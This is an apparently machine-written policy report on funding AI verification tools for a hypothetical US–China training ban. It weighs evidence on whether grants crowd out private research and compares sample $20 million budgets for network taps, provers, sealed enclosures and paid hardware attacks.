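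On the other hand, a grant can attract private money by paying for a prototype that shows investors an idea works. It can also cover fixed costs, such as a laboratory's $3 million rack of AI chips, after which each further experiment costs much less. A government contract can lead companies to expect more orders. A grant usually doesn't, because it commits nobody to buying the result. But some companies would have done part of a contract's research at their own expense to improve their chances of winning it.

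### What the older studies found

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results from studies of public and private research spending. One third found that public money replaced private money on balance.

| Data used | Sets of results | Found net replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Single firms or parts of firms, United States | 12 | 7 |
| Single firms or parts of firms, other countries | 7 | 2 |
| Whole industries or countries, United States | 9 | 2 |
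| Whole industries or countries, outside the United States | 5 | 0 |

Studies of firms find much more often than studies of industries or countries that public money replaces private investment. This may be partly because grants also help companies that don't receive them, which a study of single firms would miss. But a scientific breakthrough can also lead governments and companies to spend more on the same field at the same time, which makes it look as if public money attracted private money. The review by David and colleagues declines to give a single answer because the programmes differ so much. The American results also draw heavily on data from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, and defence and space contracts had an unusually large role in American research funding. Replacement seems common enough that a funder should plan for it, but the review doesn't give a rate that could be applied to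 a particular grant.

Even when public money attracts private money, the effect can take years, and an agreement on AI might need its verification tools sooner. The review describes a study by Toole of drug research, which compared seven classes of medical technology over 15 years. When the stock of public basic research was 10% larger, companies spent about 5% more on their own research, but only after six to eight years.

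Higher pay is another reason to be careful with results that measure research in dollars. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds slowly to higher pay. Using US wage survey data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concludes that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30–50% too high. A programme that seemed to add $1.50 of research would then have added $1.00 to $1.15.

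Goolsbee studied national budgets, and *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* gives the period as 1968 to 1994. A $10 million grant would not change what engineers earn across the United States, but it could change the pay of the few people who understand both cryptography and AI chips. It matters to a verification funder where the new staff come from. Hiring someone away from a blockchain payments project does almost no harm to an agreement, whereas hiring from another verification group only moves the work from one group to another.

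### Small grants to young energy firms

The clearest evidence that grants can attract private money comes from the US Department of Energy's programme for small businesses. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, used confidential records of how officials ranked the applicants in each competition. On average about ten firms applied and fewer than two won. A separate office decided how many would win, so the officials didn't know where the cutoff would fall. Firms just above and just below it should have been much alike, and any later difference between them is probably due to the grant. (Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.)

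A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. More than two-thirds of the effect on venture capital came within two years. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of venture capital. A later analysis for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019), found that winners had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without a grant.

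The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes. Oscilla Power, which builds devices that generate electricity from ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 and used it to test its design. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive told Howell that the tests had helped. The recognition that came with the award probably mattered little, since the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed. Santoleri et al. tested this directly with a European programme that gave some firms a mark of quality but no money, and those firms did no better afterwards. This suggests that a funder of AI verification would help a promising project more by paying for its prototype than by endorsing it.

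Larger grants did much less. Winners could apply for a further $1 million, which had no measurable effect on employment, revenue or wages. It doubled firms' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but the smaller grant increased patents far more per dollar. This may be partly because of which firms applied. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the larger grant. Howell's draft adds that just over half of the winners that had found venture capital didn't apply. The larger grants may therefore have gone mostly to firms that investors had passed over. The larger grant's estimated effects are also less certain, because too few firms applied in each competition to compare those near a cutoff.

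The small grants helped most where private money was hardest to find: among young firms, in immature markets such as solar and wind, and in years with less venture capital. Each award a firm had already received reduced the effect of a further award on its patents by about 20%.

Most AI verification projects are also young and short of private money, which is a reason to give many small first grants. But investors backed the energy firms because they expected those firms to sell something. A network tap for rival states has no established customers, so even a working prototype may not attract investors. The next stage would then need public money too. The weak record of the larger energy grants is poor evidence about that case, because energy firms with good prototypes could turn to investors instead.

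Howell's results also can't show whether total investment in energy startups rose, since investors may have moved money from other companies. She found no sign that the winners harmed the losers within the programme.

Some of the money went into higher pay, though not quite in the way Goolsbee describes. Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, found that the gains went to people who already worked at the winning firms, and more to those who had been there longest. The firms seem to have shared a windfall with their staff rather than outbid other firms for new workers. The grants also led them to hire more people.

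### Defence research and the promise of a buyer

Governments often fund research in industries that already look promising, which makes it hard to tell what their money caused. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, addressed this by using changes in defence research, since military budgets usually change for reasons other than an industry's commercial prospects. They studied industries across OECD countries and, separately, firms in France. When government-funded research rose by 10%, private research in the same industry or firm rose by about 5–6%.

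This is good evidence against the view that public money generally replaces private money. However, defence companies can expect a ministry to buy what they develop, often for decades, which may explain the result. Mirko Draca's study of military purchases from 1966 to 2003 fits this explanation. He found that military sales did more for innovation than ordinary civilian ones, according to *Guns and Butter*, from the Washington think tank ITIF.

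The terms of a programme also matter. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small firms at the same time, one that specified the technology it wanted and an open one that let firms propose their own ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind, and finds that the open competitions led to more new technology in use, as measured by later defence contracts. A verification funder could likewise ask for any reliable way to show that a server isn't holding a hidden model, instead of specifying a memory test. But a foundation, unlike the Air Force, usually can't buy the resulting technology itself.

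A government could create a similar incentive by promising to buy equipment that doesn't exist yet. Suppose it offered $20,000 each for 1,000 sealed server enclosures that survived an agreed set of attacks (invented figures). The government would pay up to $20 million, and only if a company succeeded. But a company that saw only a 10% chance of the government keeping its promise would value the promise at about $2 million, and might not try.

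*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) compares how the different things that public research money produces affected established American firms. To separate cause from coincidence, the study used changes in research budgets that came from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. People trained at universities helped companies innovate, while inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own. Abstract knowledge had little or no effect by itself. Training specialists therefore looks like a good use of public money for verification, and it would also ease the shortage that pushes up pay.

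Public funding can still be useful when it replaces a company's work. If a university designs a good network tap and a company drops its own plan for one, the states still get a tap, and possibly one that both of them can examine. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that American non-defence research has returned 140–210% since the Second World War, counting benefits to the whole economy. At returns that high, a programme can be worthwhile even if it replaces some private spending. But the estimate is an average over five large agencies, so a funder can't use it to choose between grants.

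### A simple model of where $10 million adds most

Research money usually buys more progress in a field with little funding than in one with a lot. A simple way to represent this is to let the benefit rise with the natural logarithm of relevant funding, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Let *F* be the commercial spending on a technology and *t* its transfer share, the fraction that also helps AI verification. Relevant funding is then *tF*. A grant *g*, all of it for work that verification needs, adds

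ln(*tF* + *g*) − ln(*tF*) = ln(1 + *g*/(*tF*))

The table applies this to a grant of $10 million. The funding levels are invented.

| Field | Total funding (*F*) | Transfer share (*t*) | Relevant funding (*tF*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology | $200 million | 100% | $200 million | 0.05 |
| Commercial technology | $200 million | 50% | $100 million | 0.10 |
| Commercial technology | $200 million | 20% | $40 million | 0.22 |
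| Commercial technology | $200 million | 5% | $10 million | 0.69 |
| Inspection method without buyers | $10 million | 100% | $10 million | 0.69 |

The grant does about 14 times as much good in the inspection field if all the commercial spending carries over, but equal good in both fields if only 5% does. The choice therefore depends heavily on the share that carries over, which is still unknown for blockchain proofs.

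A low transfer share makes a commercial technology a better place for a grant because the market has left most of the relevant work undone, and the formula assumes that the whole grant goes to that work. If the company instead spends the grant as it spends its own money, only *tg* goes to that work, and the gain is ln(1 + *g*/*F*), which is 0.05 whatever the transfer share. With a transfer share of 5%, a grant restricted to verification work is worth 14 times as much as an unrestricted grant to the same company.

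The formula also treats progress on every method as equally useful to an agreement. A funder can correct for this by multiplying each gain by the method's value. With a transfer share of 20%, the commercial technology would have to be about three times as valuable as the inspection method to justify the funding. Its value might be much lower than that under a ban on training, if it can only verify declared work while the inspection method can find undeclared work.

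If half the grant replaces the company's own spending, the gain in the first row falls from 0.05 to about 0.025. If the grant attracts an equal amount of private money, the gain rises to about 0.10. Both changes are about twofold, which is small next to the 14-fold difference between the fields, so a rough estimate of the relevant money already in a field may help a funder more than a precise estimate of crowding out.

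### When the model gives the wrong answer

Some methods have little funding because they don't work, so a logarithm exaggerates the value of funding very small fields. Under the formula, a method with only $10,000 of funding would gain 6.9 from the same grant, ten times as much as the inspection method in the table.

Many projects also produce nothing useful until they have a certain amount of funding. Suppose a network tap needs $30 million to design, build and test against a capable attacker, and the field has $10 million. A grant of another $10 million would achieve nothing unless someone else added the last $10 million. The same grant might fix known bugs in a commercial prover within a year. A funder with $20 million could finish the tap, which would change the comparison between the two projects.

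Some tools are useful only together. If an agreement needs both proofs of declared work and monitoring for undeclared work, and these have independent 90% and 20% chances of being ready in time, the chance that both will be ready is 18%. Raising the chance for monitoring by ten percentage points brings this to 27%, but raising the chance for proofs by the same amount brings it only to 20%. If proofs were the tool with the 20% chance, the funder should support them instead, however much commercial funding they already had. Tools can also depend on each other directly. For example, money for network taps may be wasted if nobody also pays for a way to recover the keys to encrypted traffic.

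A deadline favours tools that are nearly finished. Suppose the commercial technology will certainly be ready when states need it, but the inspection method may not be. The inspection method's expected gain is then 0.69 times the chance that it is ready. If all commercial spending carries over, the commercial technology is the better choice only when that chance is below about 7%. If 20% carries over, the threshold rises to about 32%. A funder who expects an agreement within two years might reasonably decide differently from one who expects it in ten.

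The supply of specialists may be the most immediate limit. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, the $10 million needed to double the inspection field's budget would pay for 25 more people. If the field can find only five and the rest of the money goes into higher pay, the amount of work rises by a fifth and the gain is 0.18 instead of 0.69. That is still nearly four times the gain in the best-funded commercial field. But if no new people join, the gain is zero, and even a crowded field that can find staff would be a better choice.

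Private funding can also change after the grant. If commercial spending fell from $200 million to $50 million, the gain in the first row would rise from 0.05 to 0.18. Howell likewise found that grants did more when venture capital was scarce. If crypto markets slumped for a long time, work on blockchain provers that companies now pay for could come to need a grant.

### Different answers within one technology

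Zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing are each too broad a category for funders to support or reject as a whole. Work on proofs, for example, includes some tasks that several companies are competing to do and others that nobody has promised to pay for.

| Task | Who would probably pay without a grant | Likely additionality |
|---|---|---|
| Faster provers for ordinary programs | Blockchain companies | Low |
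| Prototype provers for language models | Anthropic and a few smaller companies | Low to moderate |
| Outside audits and maintenance of those provers | Nobody has committed to it | High |
| Proofs of training | Mostly universities, on a small scale | High |

In an invented example, companies spend $100 million a year on general provers, of which 20%, or $20 million, helps AI verification, while proofs of training receive $2 million in total. If progress grows with the logarithm of useful spending, a $2 million grant for faster general provers adds ln(1 + 2/20), or about 0.10, and the same grant for proofs of training adds ln 2, or about 0.69.

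Proofs of training aren't the right choice for every agreement, even though their additionality is high. They could help enforce a cap on the computing used in declared runs, where the sevenfold advantage would matter. They would have almost no value under the imagined ban, because any forbidden run would be undeclared. Auditing and maintaining provers for language models would be useful under both agreements, since enforcing either one requires knowing which model a data centre is running.

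Similarly, ordinary customers pay for confidential computing and power metering products, but not for tests of whether a hostile owner could defeat them.

These divisions can change quickly. If Anthropic decided to offer provable inference as a product, it would have to maintain the prover itself, and a five-year maintenance grant made the month before would mostly save the company money. Paying one year at a time would limit the loss to the public funder, though specialists may not take a job that could end after a year.

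## How funders can divide money between the approaches

Few funders have set money aside specifically for AI verification, and their announcements often don't show how much they later paid. A new funder needs to distinguish money promised from money paid, because a promised grant may never arrive and two organisations may report the same grant.

### What funders have promised and paid

The clearest record is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which covers a grant round from that year. Three funders expected to give $4.1 million: $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. A flexHEG is a small secure processor that sits next to an AI chip inside a sealed enclosure, checks what the chip is doing and can enforce agreed rules. Amodo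 and another recipient, Earendil, were together due to get almost 63% of the money. The fund published these sums as recommendations and warned that some grants might not go through.

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also mentions this round, so anyone adding up both organisations' grants could count its $1 million twice. Tallinn separately gave Saturn Data $500,000 that year for flexHEG prototypes, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that republishes grant records.

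In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, invited proposals for hardware that helps verify how AI chips are used. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June. In a review of its year, Longview said it had directed more than $50 million across all its causes and named this hardware as a field it had helped, but it didn't say how much that field received. Longview offers the spending report for its *Frontier AI Fund* to potential donors of more than $100,000. Smaller funders may therefore have to ask Longview directly what it has funded to avoid paying for the same work.

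If every funder paid in full, these philanthropic commitments would total between $6.6 million and $14.6 million. In 2026, the organisers of the AViD workshop also offered quick research grants, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. Both closed to applicants in June, and *AViD Workshop 2026* gives no budget for either. The incubator may matter more than its cost suggests, because the field is short of people.

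*Scaling Trust*, a much larger British programme, has nearly £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. Its main purpose is instead to let AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) negotiate with one another and check that each keeps its side of a deal. The tools for this overlap with those for verifying a treaty. In its thesis for the programme, ARIA relies on advanced cryptography and secure hardware, and says demand from the cryptocurrency and AI industries has improved both. ARIA also wants agents to be able to promise that they have erased their memory, which resembles a memory challenge in a data centre.

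ARIA has not yet awarded all of the money. It finished a set of exploratory projects in February 2026 and has funded others from a call that closed in March. ARIA's *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible* describes a further call, with grants of £200,000 to £2 million for tools and £100,000 to £3 million for basic research. The latest deadline for applications was October 31. ARIA is also building an Arena for contests between attackers and defenders, with a prize pool of several million pounds. It had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. If a tenth of the programme's budget (an invented share) went to work that produced something inspectors could use, that would be about £5 million, more than the whole flexHEG round.

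The US agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the AI Forge programme in June 2026. Griffin (2026), writing for a site that lists grants, says it will pay roughly $750,000 to $3 million per project for university research on understanding AI models, controlling them and making them robust to attack. Some of that research could help verification, but verification isn't one of the programme's three subjects.

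### The Institute for Progress's plan

Two months later the Institute for Progress proposed a programme aimed at verification itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry would jointly lead a consortium that would decide which claims need checking and by when, give grants to technical teams, and coordinate several larger projects.

One project is a set of shared testbeds where researchers could tamper with AI hardware and break it. The institute thinks an ideal cluster for this might cost tens of millions of dollars and hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate equipment. Another project is a series of small philanthropic prizes for solving well-defined problems.

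A more elaborate contest would imitate a treaty. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than one megawatt to run real AI work on. The teams would then sign mock agreements, such as one that allows inference but not training, and install verification equipment on their own clusters or, by agreement, on each other's. Teams would win prizes for breaking the rules without getting caught or for proving that a rival had broken them. The institute concedes that no contest could match the attacks a powerful state would attempt, but the contest would still test a complete system against people who want to defeat it, which almost nobody has done.

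The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a verifiable data centre, to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost. The institute gives no price for it. The nearest figure is for a data centre designed to prevent the theft of model weights, which the research organisation RAND estimates would cost $37–50 million for a first version and $277–345 million for a large one. The institute treats such a secure data centre as a separate project, because equipment that lets inspectors see more can also give thieves a way in. Even so, the estimate suggests that a funder with $20 million could not build a verifiable data centre alone.

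DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, on the model of Vela, and the NSF would fund the underlying science. The NSF might not need new money from Congress, because it has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, an initiative for research that needs more equipment than a university laboratory can afford.

The institute supports public funding because it thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to finish alone, at least without a consortium to coordinate the work. Ammann and Dalrymple make a related argument about flexHEGs in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They write that no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and that even if the market eventually produced them, it would be too late for the many data centres that companies will build over the next few years. (Ammann has an interest in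 such public programmes, since ARIA's funding page lists her as a programme director in the research area that includes Scaling Trust.) The argument is weaker for proving which model is running, because Anthropic has announced its own prototype for that.

The institute acknowledges that foreign governments may trust the tools less if the US government helps build them, but it thinks the need for speed outweighs this. Accepting that loss of trust seems reasonable for research that other countries can repeat, such as measuring how much power a training run uses. It is riskier for a device that Chinese inspectors would have to rely on. Publishing the device's design would help, as would inviting Chinese engineers to examine it before it is final.

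Some smaller efforts resemble parts of this plan. Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea of an adversarial contest, and ARIA's Arena could test some of the same skills. AI Forge predates the request to DARPA and the NSF and covers other subjects, so it is not a response to that request.

### Choosing how to pay

A prize suits a problem when the funder can measure a solution but can't tell who is likely to find it. The overhead of proofs for language models is a good example. The rules would have to fix the model, the hardware, the minimum provable security and what the proof must cover. Otherwise a team could win with a fast prover that leaks the weights or checks only the last word of an answer. The Institute for Progress cites ZPrize as a precedent, where average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold. It also suggests a prize for methods that can identify a data centre's work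 from its power use and similar readings, even after someone has tampered with those readings.

Prizes pay only after the work is done, so teams must fund themselves until then. A prize for a network tap might attract only large companies, because entrants would need both savings and a rack of AI chips.

Grants are better for inspection prototypes, where the builder has to work out what the device should do as well as how to make it. Longview preferred ideas that could be ready within one to five years, and gave priority to those that work through a software update or an addition to existing chips. A funder also has to decide how tightly to restrict a grant. Most grants in the 2024 round were described as general support. This suits a group that works only on verification, because it can drop a bad design without asking permission, but a chip company could use general support to pay for work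 it had already planned.

Shared testbeds make sense when several groups need the same expensive machine. If six teams each need a $3 million rack for two months a year, sharing one rack saves $15 million compared with buying six. The owner must let the teams cut cables, open servers and replace firmware, which rules out most rented equipment. A donated rack may come with conditions on what researchers can publish, so the funder should agree on those terms before accepting it. The rack will also become outdated quickly, and a tap that works on it may not work on the next generation of links.

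A funder can promise to buy equipment that works but has no customer. The Institute for Progress describes a US Energy Department programme that acts as a guaranteed customer for new power lines and has supported nearly 1,000 miles of them. None of the institute's verification proposals includes a similar promise, although a verifiable data centre would be a first customer for such equipment.

Such a promise may need to be generous. In the imagined treaty, each state's data centre has about $300 million worth of chips. The two states together would spend about $6 million on verification equipment at Cankaya's ideal limit of 1%, and $60 million at his upper limit of 10%. If the equipment cost $30 million to design (an invented figure), sales at the lower limit would never repay it. The funder would have to pay for the design separately or commit to buying equipment for many more data centres.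 A foundation could make its promise more believable by depositing the money with a third party, but it couldn't guarantee that a government would let anyone install the equipment.

Paying people to attack a system is the right way to test a claim about its security. Longview suggested three forms: a dedicated team, a closed competition for vetted experts with time and resources, and a competition open to anyone. An open competition can work for software that people can download. A sealed server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and may take months to open without damage, so a dedicated team is more practical for testing one.

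The funder should define a successful attack as the treaty would. Longview thinks that no hardware will stop a state that doesn't mind getting caught, and that an ordinary company's compliance can be checked without special hardware. It therefore concentrates on states that will cheat only if they expect to escape notice. For them, an attack succeeds only if inspectors examine the machine afterwards and find nothing wrong. If the attackers fail, the report should include how long they tried and what equipment they used, since a week of failure is weak evidence of what a state could do in a year.

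### Three budgets for $20 million

Suppose a funder has $20 million to spend over three years and wants to support the imagined treaty, which bans training in one declared data centre in each state. The amounts below are invented, except for the price of the rack, and show what each strategy would have to leave out.

| Work | Only what markets neglect | Only the last step | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
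| Network tap with committed records | $7 million | – | $2 million |
| Recomputation and memory challenges | $4 million | – | $1 million |
| Power meters in a working data centre | $2 million | – | $1 million |
| Sealed server enclosure and second signing device | – | $9 million | $3 million |
| Audit and upkeep of a language-model prover | – | $7 million | $2 million |
| Standard way to identify a model | – | $1 million | $1 million |
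| Rack of AI chips for testing | $3 million | – | $3 million |
| Paid attacks | $4 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Held back for 18 months | – | – | $5 million |

### Fund only what markets neglect

The best argument for this strategy is that nobody else is likely to pay for the evidence a ban on training needs most. Cloud customers and blockchain companies will keep improving their own tools whatever the funder does, but they have no reason to find out whether a data centre is doing work that its records leave out.

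The first budget would pay for a tap that records everything entering and leaving a few racks, and a way to re-run a sample of the recorded work. It would also pay for power meters and memory challenges to detect work missing from the records. A separate team would spend $4 million trying to hide a training run from all of these checks. Excluding the rack, the budget comes to $17 million. That would pay for about 14 specialists for three years at $400,000 each per year, if none of it went to parts.

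The strategy is most likely to fail because the funder can't find those people. Fewer than 50 people work on inspection worldwide, so hiring 14 from within the field would mostly move them from one project to another. The strategy could also produce good instruments that never become a complete system. If commercial secure hardware wasn't good enough, and the funder had done nothing to improve it, inspectors might know how much data crossed a boundary but be unable to confirm which model had produced it.

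The attackers should therefore start early, on rough prototypes. The funder should stop supporting the tap if, after 18 months, it still misses traffic at the speed of ordinary AI links, or if operators can't recover the keys that inspectors need to read its recordings. Power meters and memory challenges don't depend on reading the traffic, so the remaining money could go to them. If a company starts selling a suitable tap for another purpose, the funder should pay only for the features that let two rival states control the tap together.

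### Pay for the last step

Adapting commercial tools could produce something useful much sooner than building a special inspection device. Secure chips are already in data centres, and there are open-source provers for language models. Other customers will also keep paying for much of the engineering, which funders can't count on with a specially built device. If two governments wanted a limited agreement within two years, adapting commercial tools might be the only approach with anything ready to install.

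The largest share of the second budget, $9 million, would go to an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened a server and to a second signing device that both states can examine. Another $1 million would pay for an outside audit of a prover, and $6 million would pay five specialists to maintain the prover for three years. The last $1 million would pay for a common way to identify models, so that both states know they are approving the same one.

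The budget might not cover a full flexHEG. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* suggested starting a dedicated organisation with $2–10 million and having working devices in two to three years. Ammann and Dalrymple estimated that a three-year programme would cost about $30 million and produce a mature prototype, not a finished product. Longview's figure is lower partly because it covers only the first grant. A device that signs reports but doesn't enforce rules should be simpler than a full flexHEG.

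This strategy fails if the last step turns out to require most of the work. A chip maker may refuse to let a second device measure its software, and a new generation of servers may not fit the enclosure. Even if the strategy succeeds completely, proofs and signed reports would cover only the machines and work that an operator declares.

If the hired attackers extract a signing key and inspectors then find no trace of tampering on the server, the funder should stop treating attestation as evidence against a state and move the unspent money to instruments outside the chips. If the company that developed the prover decides to maintain it, the funder could spend whatever remains of the $6 million on something else.

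### Spread the money

Spreading the money makes sense if the funder can't tell which route will fail. Suppose the funder divides its budget equally among three routes, and each then has an independent 35% chance of producing a usable tool. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. Spreading is better if putting everything into one route would raise that route's chance only to 55%.

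But small grants may not be enough to finish anything. If a third of the money gave each route only a 15% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would fall to 39%, and concentrating the money on one route would be better. In the third budget, $2 million for the network tap would pay about three specialists for 18 months. They could find out whether a tap can keep up with current links, but they probably couldn't build one that a state would trust.

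Success on one route may also not be enough, because verifying the ban on training requires evidence of which model is running and evidence that no other work is going on. If this took tools from any two of the three routes, the chance of getting them would be only 28%, even with the more hopeful odds. A funder who backed one route would then depend on someone else for the second.

Under the third budget, the first 18 months are therefore a test. The funder would hold back $5 million, then give it to the work that had made the most progress against an agreed target. The target for the tap could be to record a rack's traffic for 30 days without a gap. For the enclosure, it could be for inspectors to notice every attempt by the hired team to open it. Setting the targets beforehand matters because every grantee will have a reason to ask for more time after 18 months.

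Spreading money across several approaches helps less if they share a weakness. Taps, power meters and enclosed servers all depend on seals that reveal tampering. If attackers could open and reclose the seals without leaving a trace, three seemingly separate projects would fail together. In that case, the $5 million should go to better seals, or to proofs, which don't depend on whether anyone has tampered with the machine.

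Diplomatic negotiations could change the division of funding as much as laboratory results could. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and China to use their new AI dialogue to discuss which verification tools each would use, and where. If either government ruled out foreign devices inside its data centres, even a tap that worked perfectly might go unused.
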